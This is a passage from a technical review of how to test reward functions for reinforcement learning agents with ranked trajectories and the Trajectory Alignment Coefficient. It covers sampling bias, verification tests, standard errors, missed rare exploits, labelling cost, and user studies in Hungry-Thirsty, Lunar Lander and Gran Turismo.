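| Candidates agree | 900 | 810 | 810 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Candidates disagree | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
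| All | 1,000 | 880 | 840 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

If the person labels only the 100 disputed pairs, B appears to reverse most of the person's preferences, although it gets 84% of all pairs right. The gap between the candidates appears to be 0.80 instead of 0.08.

Reweighting can correct this. The tester draws 50 pairs at random from each group, then averages the two groups' scores, weighting each by its group's share of all pairs. For A, the expected result is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76, its score on the full set. More generally, the tester can weight each labelled pair by the inverse of its chance of selection. Here each disputed pair counts as 2 pairs and each other pair as 18.

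Weighting works only if every pair has some chance of selection, and a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives most pairs none. Small chances are also a problem, because a pair with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 pairs, so one mistaken label can move the score a long way. A separate random set is simpler and avoids both problems, but it needs more labels. Neither method can add behaviour that is missing from the pool.

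Evaluating a reward function on the same answers used to find it causes a further bias. Under the rule for answers without mistakes, every remaining reward function fits all the answers so far, so it would score 1 on those pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this by calculating TAC on their 500 recorded trajectories, which were chosen without the selection rule.

### Small tests that certify alignment

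Under strict assumptions, a handful of questions can prove that a reward function leads to the right behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a test to a driving test that a person could give to any robot. Their exact guarantee assumes that:

- the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are best under its own reward function
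- the robot's reward and the person's reward are weighted sums of the same known features
- the tester knows the person's weights and can work out the best action in every state.

They call the robot aligned if every policy that is best under its reward function is also best under the person's. To test this, they compare each best action a in a state s with each worse action b, as judged by the person's reward. Φ(s, a) lists the expected discounted feature totals if the robot takes action a and then follows the person's best policy. The robot passes if its weights w′ satisfy

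w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every such comparison. Passing guarantees alignment, because it means that departing from the person's best policy also costs the robot something under its own reward.

Most of these inequalities are redundant. To check one, the researchers leave it out and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to see whether the others imply it. A tester can also use pairs of trajectories, as long as the inequalities from those pairs together imply the original ones.

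In one gridworld, the person's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each land square and −50 for each water square. Two pairs of trajectories are enough to certify any robot that meets the assumptions. The first pair tests whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the second tests whether it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

Brown and colleagues also tested 50 randomly generated reward functions in each of many random gridworlds, and they classified the resulting agents perfectly using trajectory questions. An alternative test, in which the robot gave its action in every state where the choice mattered, needed more questions as the grid grew, even with the same number of features. The number of non-redundant inequalities grew with the number of features instead. So when the reward is a weighted sum, variety in features matters more than variety in states.

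The researchers then dropped the assumption that the tester knows the person's weights. In a driving simulation, a program asked a simulated person up to 100 questions, then removed duplicates, near-ties and redundant questions. One of the resulting tests classified every reward function correctly with only six questions. A reward function counted as aligned if it matched the simulated person on all the suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000, so the six questions predicted the answers to a much larger set. The experiment didn't check how trained agents would behave.

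With real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the test's best accuracy was 72%. The reward functions were chosen so that about half would be aligned. The researchers counted a function as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable, a criterion they call unjustified because it ignores states a reasonable policy rarely reaches. Removing more near-ties raised accuracy at first, because good reward functions had been failing the test due to mistaken answers to close questions. Removing too many lowered accuracy, because the test became so easy that bad functions passed.

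Another theorem covers every environment with the same states and the same true reward, even if the rules of movement differ. The tester builds two environments in which the robot can either stay in its current state or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst one. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the person on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the tester allows an error of 0.05. The robot should stay when the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state and take the gamble when the chance is 65%. If it does both, the value it assigns to the state is between 0.55 and 0.65. The researchers count this as two questions, but each question covers the robot's choice in every state, so with 100 states, 196 choices matter.

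Brown and colleagues warn that comparing two bad trajectories can make a test too strict. A robot can always take the best route even if its reward function misranks two bad ones. When Brown and colleagues generated larger tests from random questions, almost no reward function passed. For the same reason, the Lunar Lander pairs in which both trajectories fail could penalise a reward function whose best policy lands perfectly.

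Muslimani and colleagues (2025) object that looking only at the best policy is too narrow for an agent that learns while it works, because its performance while learning also matters. The order of bad trajectories also matters if the best behaviour becomes impossible, as in the example by Gleave and colleagues where the agent can no longer reach its preferred state. Pairs of failed trajectories therefore belong in the set if training may stop early or the environment may change. They matter much less if the agent will reliably find the best policy in an environment that stays the same.

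The assumption of shared features is the hardest to meet. The Mirage reward pays a bonus near one spot in the maze. If the tester's features don't single out that spot, Mirage isn't a weighted sum of them, and it could yield the correct answer to every question and still send the agent to the wrong place. Brown and colleagues say the features can be as complex as necessary and can come from a neural network. This makes the assumption less restrictive, but the guarantee still requires the candidate reward to use the same features as the person's reward.

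## How many trajectories give a stable ranking

A candidate reward will usually get a somewhat different score on a second set of trajectories drawn from the same source. How much this matters depends on whether the tester needs the scores themselves or only the order of the candidates. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one set and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on another, the order is the same, so the tester can pick the first candidate but still doesn't know how well it agrees with the person. If two candidates score 0.80 and 0.79 on one set and 0.79 and 0.80 on another, their scores are stable but their order is not. The finding that 12 trajectories approximate 1,200 is about the order of the candidates.

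### Comparing small sets with 1,200 trajectories

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) tested 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. People had written 31 of them for the study by Booth and colleagues, and the other 23 were additions such as rescaled versions. The experiment had four steps:

1. Rank 1,200 trajectories by their true return and calculate the TAC of all 54 reward functions on this set.
2. Draw a small set of trajectories with the return-band procedure described earlier, and calculate the 54 scores again.
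3. Compare the two lists of scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both sets put the reward functions in the same order.
4. Repeat this 50 times for each size of small set and average the correlations.

Kendall's tau is thus used twice, first to compute each TAC score and then to compare the lists of scores. The last two columns of the table convert the average correlation into reversals, which are pairs of reward functions that change order. Without ties, the share of pairs reversed is (1 − correlation)/2. The 54 reward functions form 1,431 pairs.

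| Trajectories in the small set | Average correlation | Standard deviation | Pairs of reward functions that change order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 10.3% | 147 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 8.6% | 123 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 3.5% | 50 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 1.1% | 15 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.4% | 6 |

A tester has only one set, which may be worse than average. With 12 trajectories, a set one standard deviation below the average has a correlation of 0.723, and about 14% of pairs change order. With 25, these figures are 0.894 and about 5%. Going from 12 to 25 trajectories more than halves the average number of reversals and makes a very poor set less likely. The difference between 10 and 12 could be due to chance, because 50 repeats leave an uncertainty of 0.015 to 0.02 in each of these two averages.

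Two testers who each draw their own 12 trajectories will agree with each other less than either agrees with the large set, because both of their rankings have sampling error. If their errors are independent and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the correlation between their rankings would be about 0.76, with 12% of pairs reversed.

These conversions ignore ties, which are probably common because a rescaled copy of a reward function ties with the original on every set. The tie-adjusted version of Kendall's tau leaves out tied pairs, so fewer than 1,431 pairs count.

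Different reward functions will often get the same score on a small set of trajectories. With 12 trajectories and no tied returns, a score can take only 67 values, spaced 0.03 apart. The resulting ties lower the correlation even when no pair of reward functions changes order. In an extreme case, the correlation could be 0.828 without any reversals if 31% of the pairs were tied only on the small set. A tester would then have trouble separating candidates but wouldn't put any in the wrong order.

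### What the experiment leaves out

The small sets and the large set came from the same sampling procedure, so the experiment measures sampling error (the variation due to which trajectories happen to be sampled) but cannot measure missing coverage. If the agents that produced the trajectories never exploit a faulty reward function, none of the sets will contain the exploit. The small sets could then give the same ranking as the large one, even though all of them rank the faulty function too high.

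The correlation for 500 trajectories may also be slightly too high. Muslimani and colleagues call the small sets "subsets", which suggests that they drew them from the 1,200 trajectories. If so, a set of 500 makes up 42% of the set it is compared with, while a set of 12 makes up only 1%.

The reference ranking contained no mistakes because it came from the true return. In the user study, two of the 12 trajectories had 66 and 68 steps without hunger out of 200. A person ranking them from the clips could easily put them in the wrong order.

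The task was also very simple, with a 16-square grid in one fixed layout and candidate rewards of only four numbers, so the result may not hold for more complex candidates.

Finally, the result depends on how different the 54 reward functions are. Suppose 27 are good and 27 are bad, and every set of trajectories ranks all the good ones above all the bad ones. The order of 729 of the 1,431 pairs is then fixed, so the correlation would be 0.51 even if the small sets ordered the functions within each group at random. A correlation of 0.828 would mean that 17.5% of the pairs within the groups change order, twice the rate across all pairs. The higher rate is the relevant one for a designer who is fine-tuning a reward function, because the candidates are nearly alike.

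### How precise one score is

Twelve ranked trajectories give 66 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each trajectory belongs to 11 of them, so if the candidate misplaces one trajectory, it can make 11 pairs discordant. The pairs also constrain one another, because a candidate that ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C.

The *standard error* measures how far a score from one random set typically lies from the score on an unlimited number of trajectories from the same source. When the candidate's ranking is unrelated to the person's and there are no ties, the standard error for n trajectories is

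√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics under *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*. For 12 trajectories this is √(58/1,188), or about 0.22.

For separate pairs that share no trajectories, the formula is simpler. Each pair counts as 1 if it is concordant and −1 if it is discordant, so with m pairs and a true score of τ the standard error is

√[(1 − τ²) / m]

If the true score is 0, a score computed from 66 independent pairs has a standard error of 0.12. The 66 pairs from 12 trajectories are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the score look almost twice as precise as it is.

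Scores become more precise as the candidate and the person agree more. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau in Normal and Contaminated Normal Models*, give the variance, the square of the standard error, for two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution. In terms of the true score τ, it is

variance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × [1 − τ² + 2(n − 2)(1/9 − c²)]

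where c = (2/π) arcsin(½ sin(πτ/2)). Returns need not be normally distributed for this to hold, because Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is enough that some rescaling that preserves the order would make them so. The table gives the standard errors that follow from these formulas.

| Trajectories | Pairs | True score 0 | True score 0.5 | True score 0.8 | True score 0, if the pairs were independent |
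|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of trajectories, but the information in them grows much more slowly. When the rankings are unrelated, 12 trajectories give about as much information as 20 independent pairs, and 100 give about as much as 217. In large sets, this comes to about 2.25 independent pairs per trajectory.

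The number of pairs can be a misleading guide to precision. In the 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, the 1,429 pairs from solo drives came from only 56 recordings. If those pairs were independent, the standard error for an unrelated candidate would be 0.03. With 56 trajectories it is 0.09, about what 118 independent pairs would give. If no clip appears in more than one of the 148 Lunar Lander pairs, those pairs could therefore measure a score more precisely than the driving pairs.

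The practitioners in that study saw 15 of the 148 pairs so that they would not be overwhelmed. If a candidate's true score is 0.6, a score from 15 independent pairs has a standard error of 0.21. Correcting one discordant pair raises the score by 0.13, so small improvements are hard to distinguish from chance.

Sampling error also makes the best of many candidate reward functions look better than it is. If 20 candidates ranked 12 trajectories at random, the best would score about 0.41 on average. A designer who tries many reward functions and keeps the highest-scoring one should check it on new trajectories.

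### A confidence interval from the data

The formulas above need the true score, which a tester doesn't know. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, show how to estimate the standard error from the ranked data. Take the earlier set of 12 trajectories in which one exploits the candidate, so that the candidate ranks it first instead of last and scores 0.67. The calculation has four steps:

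1. For each trajectory, subtract its discordant pairs from its concordant pairs and divide by 12. This gives −0.92 for the exploit and 0.75 for each of the others.
2. Subtract the overall score of 0.67, which leaves −1.58 and 0.08.
3. Square these 12 numbers and average them, which gives 0.215.
4. Multiply by 4, divide by 12 and take the square root. The standard error is 0.27.

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Here it would run from 0.14 to 1.19, although no score can exceed 1. For scores near the limits, Pohle and colleagues recommend the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. Calculating the interval on the stretched scale and converting its ends back gives −0.14 to 0.94, so 12 trajectories give very little information about this candidate's true score.

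Pohle and colleagues also give formulas for tau-b, the version used in TAC. When the rankings are unrelated, ties make tau-b less precise. For example, if a candidate reward function gives every success one return and every failure another, and the person's ranking has no ties, the large-sample standard error is about 22% higher than without ties, whatever the share of successes.

These methods are approximations that improve with sample size. In simulations with independent observations, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, except when the two rankings were strongly related. The Fisher transformation helped in those cases. The simulations in *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau* (1997) included samples as small as 10. The intervals that performed best also used a consistent estimate of the variance, which approaches the true variance as the sample grows.

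Lack of independence is a more serious problem for a tester who uses checkpoints, because successive checkpoints of one agent behave alike. Pohle and colleagues simulated sequences in which each observation strongly resembled the one before. Their confidence intervals were too narrow even with a correction for this resemblance, especially in short sequences. Twelve trajectories from neighbouring checkpoints may therefore contain less information than 12 from separately trained agents.

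### Why the order is more stable than the scores

When a tester scores two candidates on the same set, much of the sampling error affects both. A set with many difficult pairs lowers both scores but may leave the gap between them unchanged.

The previous section had an example in which candidate A orders 88% of pairs correctly and candidate B orders 84%. Only A is right on 7% of pairs and only B is right on 3%. On the other 90%, both are right or both are wrong, so these pairs contribute nothing to the gap. If a and b are the shares that only A and only B get right, the standard error of the gap over m independent pairs is

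2√[(a + b − (a − b)²) / m]

With 200 pairs, the standard error of the gap is 0.044. The standard errors of the scores are larger, at 0.046 for A and 0.052 for B. If the tester scored each candidate on its own 200 pairs, the standard error of the gap would be 0.069, and the tester would need almost 490 pairs per candidate to bring it down to 0.044.

Even on a shared set, 200 pairs are not quite enough to be confident that A is better. The true gap is 0.08, and it takes about 250 pairs to bring the standard error down to half of that. Ma and colleagues also found that TAC was a reliable indicator in Gran Turismo only above a certain number of preferences.

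The benefit of a shared set can be much larger when two candidates have the same serious fault. For example, the candidate that ranked one exploit first instead of last scores 0.67, with a standard error of 0.27. A second candidate that makes the same mistake and also reverses three non-overlapping pairs of neighbouring trajectories scores 0.58, with a standard error of 0.26. Applying the four steps above to the difference between the candidates gives a standard error of only 0.05 for the gap of 0.09, because the exploit lowers both scores equally.

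This helps to explain how 12 trajectories can roughly reproduce the order of 54 reward functions even though each score is so uncertain. It also means that testers can use one small set to compare candidates, but not to show that a candidate's true score is above a threshold such as 0.8. They also can't compare scores from different small sets.

### The chance of missing rare behaviour

A shared set helps much less when only one of the candidates has a serious fault and the behaviour that reveals it is rare. If a behaviour appears in a share p of trajectories, n independently drawn trajectories contain no example of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, this happens 54% of the time with 12 trajectories and about 5% of the time with 60.

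| Frequency of the behaviour | Missed by 12 draws | Missed by 25 draws | Missed by 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0.4% | almost never | 14 |
| 10% | 28% | 7% | almost never | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 28% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 89% | 78% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

For rare behaviours, the number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the frequency.

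Missing a rare behaviour can reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose 5% of trajectories exploit candidate A, so that A ranks them above all the others while the person ranks them below all the others. A orders every other pair correctly. With an unlimited supply of trajectories, 9.5% of pairs contain one exploit and one ordinary trajectory, so A's score is 1 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.81. Candidate B doesn't have this fault but makes small mistakes everywhere and scores 0.9, so B should rank first.

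With 12 random trajectories, A's score is:

- 1 in 54% of sets, which contain no exploit
- 0.67 in 34% of sets, which contain one
- 0.39 in 10% of sets, which contain two
- lower still in the remaining 2%.

If B scores exactly 0.9 every time, the tester will choose A more often than B. With 60 trajectories, the tester still chooses A in 19% of sets, because a single exploit among 60 lowers A's score only to 0.93, which is above B's 0.9.

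A confidence interval does little to reveal this. If the set contains no exploit, A scores 1 and the method of Pohle and colleagues gives a standard error of only 0.05. The Fisher transformation is infinite at 1, so it doesn't help either.

A larger set is more likely to include an exploit, but it also reduces the exploit's effect on the score, as in the delivery robot example. A tester should therefore look at the trajectories involved in the most discordant pairs as well as at the score. The tester can also leave out each trajectory in turn and recalculate the scores, which needs no new labels. If the order of the candidates depends on one trajectory, the tester should collect more trajectories of that kind before choosing.

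### Stratified sampling

A tester can ensure that every set includes a rare behaviour by dividing the available trajectories into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number from each. If 5% of recorded drives end in a crash, the tester might reserve 3 of the 12 places in each set for crashes.

Such a set contains too many crashes to represent the source. In the example with candidates A and B, a set with three exploits and nine ordinary trajectories gives A a score of 0.18 instead of 0.81. The lower score helps detect the fault, but it exaggerates how often A misranks pairs.

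Weighting each type of pair by how common it is in the source corrects this, as it did for pairs chosen by disagreement. Pairs of two ordinary trajectories make up 90.25% of all pairs, mixed pairs 9.5% and pairs of two exploits 0.25%. The scores for A on these types are 1, −1 and 1, so its weighted average is 0.81.

The three return bands in Hungry-Thirsty are also strata, and they slightly bias comparisons between sets of different sizes. With four trajectories per band, 48 of the 66 pairs (73%) contain trajectories from different bands. With 400 per band, 67% do. These pairs are usually easier to rank, so small sets give slightly higher scores. If a candidate correctly orders all pairs from different bands and 60% of those from the same band, its expected score is 0.78 with 12 trajectories and 0.73 with 1,200. The bias may have little effect on the order of the candidates, but it is another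 reason not to treat a score from 12 trajectories as an estimate of the score from 1,200.

Muslimani and colleagues could use true returns to form the bands because they had a known measure of success. A tester who relies on a person's judgement has to form strata from what is known before the ranking, such as which agent produced each trajectory or whether it ended in a crash. The tester can also use the returns under each candidate reward function. It makes sense to reserve places for the trajectories with the highest returns under each candidate, because training pushes the agent towards high returns.

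### What the labels cost

A person can rank 12 trajectories with at most 33 comparisons, instead of comparing all 66 pairs, by adding them one at a time to an ordered list. To add the twelfth, for example, the person compares it with the middle one of the 11 already ranked, then with the middle one of the remaining half, and so on, which takes at most four comparisons.

No method can guarantee to fully rank 12 trajectories with fewer than 29 comparisons. There are 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain, so 28 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²⁸ = 268,435,456 orders. The same argument gives a minimum of 84 comparisons for 25 trajectories and 525 for 100. Going from 12 to 25 trajectories roughly triples the minimum number of comparisons, and in Hungry-Thirsty it reduced the share of reversals from 8.6% to 3.5%.

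The person could instead use the 29 comparisons to judge 29 separate pairs. For a candidate with a true score of 0.5, this gives a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for ranking 12 trajectories. Ranking is slightly more precise if the true score is 0.8 (0.09, against 0.11 for separate pairs), and separate pairs are more precise if it is 0 (0.19, against 0.22 for ranking).

The bigger difference is in viewing time. Twenty-nine separate pairs contain 58 trajectories, and a lap of the racing track in the 2026 study takes about four and a half minutes. Watching 58 laps would take more than four hours, while 12 laps take less than one. But 58 trajectories have only a 5% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of trajectories. Separate pairs are therefore better when clips are short and rare faults are the main worry, and ranking is better when clips are long.

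Ratings need even fewer judgements, because the person gives each trajectory a single number. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) turned existing ratings from six or seven people into pairs for two simulated robot tasks, averaging 9,900 pairs per person for Reacher and 5,700 for Hopper. About 140 rated trajectories are enough to form 9,900 pairs if no two ratings are equal. For a candidate unrelated to the ratings, those 9,900 pairs would be equivalent to about 310 independent pairs. However, ratings on a short scale produce many ties, and a person's standards may drift while rating.

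Label errors mean that every method needs more data. An error rate of e shrinks the expected gap between two candidates by the same factor of 1 − 2e as their scores, but hardly changes the gap's sampling error. The tester then needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% errors and 2.8 times as many with 20%. In the example with a true gap of 0.08, 20% errors raise the number of independent pairs needed from about 250 to about 690.

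A mistake can do more harm in a ranking built by insertion, because one wrong answer can send a trajectory to the wrong half of the list and put several pairs in the wrong order. The person can guard against this by comparing each newly placed trajectory with its neighbours, which adds at most two comparisons per trajectory.

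## Whether the score predicts how a trained agent behaves

The experiment with 12 and 1,200 trajectories in Hungry-Thirsty measured how well a small set reproduces the order from a large one, but a designer usually wants to know which reward function will produce the better agent. Even an unlimited number of trajectories might not show this, because training pushes the agent towards the behaviour with the highest return and sometimes fails altogether.

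Suppose that, with scores from an unlimited set of trajectories, the higher-scoring reward function produces the better agent in 80% of pairs. If using only 12 trajectories reverses the order of 8.6% of pairs, as in Hungry-Thirsty, and these reversals are unrelated to the score's other mistakes, the higher-scoring function would produce the better agent in about 75% of pairs (0.914 × 0.8 + 0.086 × 0.2). Adding trajectories can raise this to at most 80%.

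Predicting how trained agents behave can also take far more comparisons than reproducing a rough order. Two reward functions with true scores of 0.70 and 0.72 may lead to very different agents. If they order 10% of pairs differently, it takes about 4,000 independent pairs to be fairly confident which score is higher.

### Predicting preferences in Gran Turismo

Ma and colleagues tested the score against trained agents. In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions, and their system trains one agent on each of the five with the highest TAC. A vision-language model then compares every pair of agents, which gives ten preferences, and the language model revises the winner's reward function. Ten runs of four rounds produced 200 agents and 400 preferences.

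The researchers then checked how well TAC predicts those preferences:

1. Draw a random subset of the 400 preferences.
2. For each pair of agents that the vision-language model compared, calculate the TAC of their two reward functions on the subset.
3. Predict that the model preferred the agent whose reward function has the higher TAC.
4. Count how many of the 400 predictions are right.

The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the subset had around 100 preferences or more. A full run of the system collected only 40, and the last ten arrived after the final use of the filter that relied on TAC. The filter therefore never had more than 30 preferences, and it had none in the first round. Ma and colleagues conclude that it probably contributed little. Three of the ten runs produced agents that placed better than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent trained on a reward function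 written by experts, but this is not evidence for TAC.

Even the figure of 100 may be too low, because the subsets came from the same preferences that the scores had to predict. Suppose the vision-language model preferred agent A to agent B. Each agent learned to maximize its own reward function, so each function probably gives its own agent's race the higher average reward. If this preference is in the subset, it raises the score of A's function and lowers that of B's, which helps the scores predict that same preference. A subset of 100 contains a quarter of the preferences to be predicted, and the full set contains all of them. Drawing the subsets from nine runs and predicting the preferences in the tenth would avoid this overlap.

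On the other hand, the candidates were hard to tell apart because, after the first round, all the functions in a run were revisions of the previous winner. The agents had also trained for only 300 epochs instead of the usual 1,500 and had probably not finished learning, so some preferences may reflect how quickly an agent learned.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that reward functions can agree closely on recorded races and still produce different agents. Ma and colleagues took two reward functions that had produced poor agents and adjusted the weights until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with those of their best function. They measured the correlation on races recorded at different stages of a single training run. After retraining, agents using one of the adjusted functions placed better than before but collided more often, and didn't match the best function's agents.

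### Why the two numbers do not conflict

The results from Hungry-Thirsty and Gran Turismo answer different questions under different conditions.

| | Hungry-Thirsty | Gran Turismo |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | True return, without mistakes | Judgements of a vision-language model |
| Task | A grid of 16 squares | Racing against 19 opponents |
| Recordings | Episodes of 200 steps | Segments of long races |
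| Candidates | 54 tables of four numbers | 200 programs written by a language model |
| Target | The order of the candidates on 1,200 trajectories | Which of two trained agents the model preferred |

Ranked trajectories and pairwise preferences are also different units. For an unrelated candidate, 12 ranked trajectories give only about as much information as 20 independent pairs. In Gran Turismo, 100 random preferences involve about 137 of the 200 recorded agents, so they contain much more information. Twelve trajectories can be enough to roughly order very different candidates, but they are far too few to predict which of two similar candidates will produce the better racer.

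### Mistakes in the labels

Some of the difficulty in Gran Turismo comes from the labels. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to judge 20 to 30 pairs of agents each. People agreed with each other on 78.54% of judgements, and the vision-language model agreed with people on 74.14%. The model's agreement with people fell to 71.48% when it had only recorded race data and to 62.96% when it had only video.

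If every pair has a correct answer and the judges' mistakes are independent, these figures imply that a person is wrong about 12% of the time and the model about 18%. An error rate of 18% multiplies expected scores by 0.64, so a tester needs about 2.4 times as many pairs. At that rate, even a method that always identified the better agent would match only 82% of the model's labels.

The judges may instead disagree because they have different priorities. The model and the people had to judge which agent was better at winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. If one person cares more about winning and another about avoiding collisions, more labels will not produce a ranking that satisfies both.

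Consistent mistakes can instead make the score look like a better predictor than it is. The same model supplied both the preferences used to calculate TAC and the preferences that TAC was meant to predict. It watched at most the first three minutes of races that last 10 to 30 minutes, so it could miss an agent that drives badly later on. A reward function that favours such agents may get a high score, and the model may then prefer the agent trained on it, although a person who watched the whole race would not.

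### Choosing between two reward functions

Two user studies tested whether the score helps practitioners find reward functions that produce good agents. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, using an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant worked under three conditions: seeing the reward functions alone, with their TAC, and with both their TAC and a plot comparing the two rankings.

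A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function had a higher true return both at the end of training and over training as a whole. To reduce the influence of any one algorithm, the researchers trained agents with three algorithms, each with 18 settings and ten random seeds, and averaged the results.

Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it and 95% with the score and the plot. Without the score, six of the 11 did no better than guessing. Participants took an average of 661 seconds without the score, 334 with it and 393 with the score and the plot, although these differences were not statistically significant. The times exclude ranking the trajectories.

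The improvement is large, but the conditions favored the score. The true return determined both the "expert" ranking and which agents counted as better. Some of the reward functions also led to agents that almost never ate, so one function in a pair could be far better than the other. The researchers warn that the score could mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

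### Designing a reward function from scratch

In the second study, Muslimani and colleagues (2026) asked another group of 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, covering things such as approaching the pad, using the engines, crashing and landing safely. Participants saw 15 of the 148 pairs of clips that the expert, one of the researchers, had labelled, along with each clip's return under their own weights. Six participants also saw the TAC of their reward function, and the other five did not.

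The researchers trained five agents on each final reward function and tested them in 125 flights. On average, agents landed on the pad in 63% of flights when the designer had seen the score and in 20% when the designer had not. Designers who saw the score also reported a lower workload, 2.81 compared with 4.07 on a seven-point scale.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Of the five participants without the score, four designed functions whose agents never landed on the pad, and the fifth designed one whose agents landed in 124 of 125 flights. The reported p-value for the difference in landings, 0.042, matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helps. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.083. The study offers some evidence that the score helps designers, but it is too small to show by how much.

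### Scores and landings

The paper lists the TAC and landing rate for every participant's reward function, so we can also test whether TAC predicts the landing rate. The table also includes the environment's default reward function.

| TAC | Landing rate | Designer saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | No |
| 0.41 | 0 | No |
| 0.42 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0 | No |
| 0.62 | 1.000 | Yes |
| 0.62 | 1.000 | Default reward |
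| 0.64 | 0.992 | No |
| 0.68 | 0 | No |
| 0.73 | 0.168 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | Yes |
| 0.76 | 1.000 | Yes |
| 0.81 | 0.992 | Yes |

These scores almost certainly come from all 148 pairs. With 15 pairs and no ties, the only possible scores between 0.5 and 0.85 are 0.60 and 0.73, so most of the scores in the table would be impossible. With 148 pairs, possible scores are less than 0.014 apart, and every score in the table is possible without ties except 0.75, which requires one. The mismatches between scores and landings are therefore not simply a result of using 15 pairs.

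The 11 participants' functions form 43 pairs with different landing rates. In 34 of them (79%), the function with the higher TAC also had the higher landing rate. Much of this agreement comes from the three lowest-scoring functions, which have obvious faults: one rewards the agent for crashing, and the other two reward it for moving away from the pad. Without these three, the share falls to 16 of 25 pairs (64%).

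Two of the three highest-scoring functions produced agents that land almost every time, so a tester who trained agents on only those three would have found them. But rejecting every function that scored below 0.7 would have eliminated two equally good ones and the default reward.

Failed training may explain why the function that scored 0.73 had a landing rate of only 0.168. This function rewards only a safe landing, so an agent that has never landed gets no sign that it is improving. The reward also doesn't depend on where the agent lands, so some agents may have landed safely outside the pad.

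Agents trained on the function that scored 0.68 never landed on the pad, while agents trained on the one that scored 0.62 always did, even though the two functions are similar. Both add 10 for a safe landing and subtract 10 for a crash, and they give the same rewards for approaching the pad and touching the ground. The main differences are that the higher-scoring function penalises tilting more heavily and subtracts 0.1 for every step on which an engine fires. After 100 such steps, the engine penalties cancel out the reward for landing, so the agent may learn to leave the engines off before it learns to land. The engine penalty could even have raised the function's score, because the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover that wasted fuel.

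A score of 0.62 from 148 independent pairs has a standard error of about 0.06, so another set of pairs might reverse the order of these two functions. The clips may also leave out the behavior learned by the agents that never landed.

### Similar scores, different agents

Muslimani and colleagues also fitted 20 reward functions directly to the 148 Lunar Lander preferences, ten with cross-entropy, the standard training objective, and ten with Soft-TAC, an objective modelled on TAC. All 20 scored between 0.80 and 0.88, above the default reward's 0.62. The agents trained on them landed less reliably, though, with average landing rates of 0.50 for cross-entropy and 0.70 for Soft-TAC. The scores are high partly because the researchers tested the functions on the same pairs they used to fit them.

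For the ten cross-entropy functions, the paper gives an average landing rate of 0.5000 with a standard error of 0.1667. Ten rates between 0 and 1 can produce these figures only if five are 1 and five are 0, or almost exactly so. Half of the functions therefore produced agents that landed every time and half produced agents that never did, even though all ten scored between 0.80 and 0.85. The researchers seem to have trained one agent per function, so luck in training may explain part of the split.

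The difference between agents is easier to trace in the Gran Turismo example. The researchers used preferences for faster laps to fit the weight for progress along the track and left the other weights fixed.

| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0.97 | 0.965 |
| Average weight for progress | About 7 | About 0.5 |
| Average lap time | 270.7 seconds | 277.7 seconds |
| Unfinished laps, out of 552 cars | 1.2 | 11 |

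Changing the weight hardly changed the order of the recorded laps, so the scores are almost equal. But it changed how much an agent gains from speed compared with the penalties it risks. The score has the same limitation with the crash penalty in the driving example.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad agent either. When the researchers fitted reward functions to preferences for timid driving, the Soft-TAC functions scored between −0.27 and −0.24, so they reversed more preferences than they matched. Yet the resulting agents were more timid than those trained on the default reward, with 1.0 collisions per race instead of 4.4 and 1.3 attempts to overtake instead of 2.7. This may be because only the weights for overtaking and collisions could change, and neither could go below zero. The fixed parts of the reward may have determined the order of the recorded races, while the larger collision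 penalty still changed what the agents learned.

### Evidence from robotics

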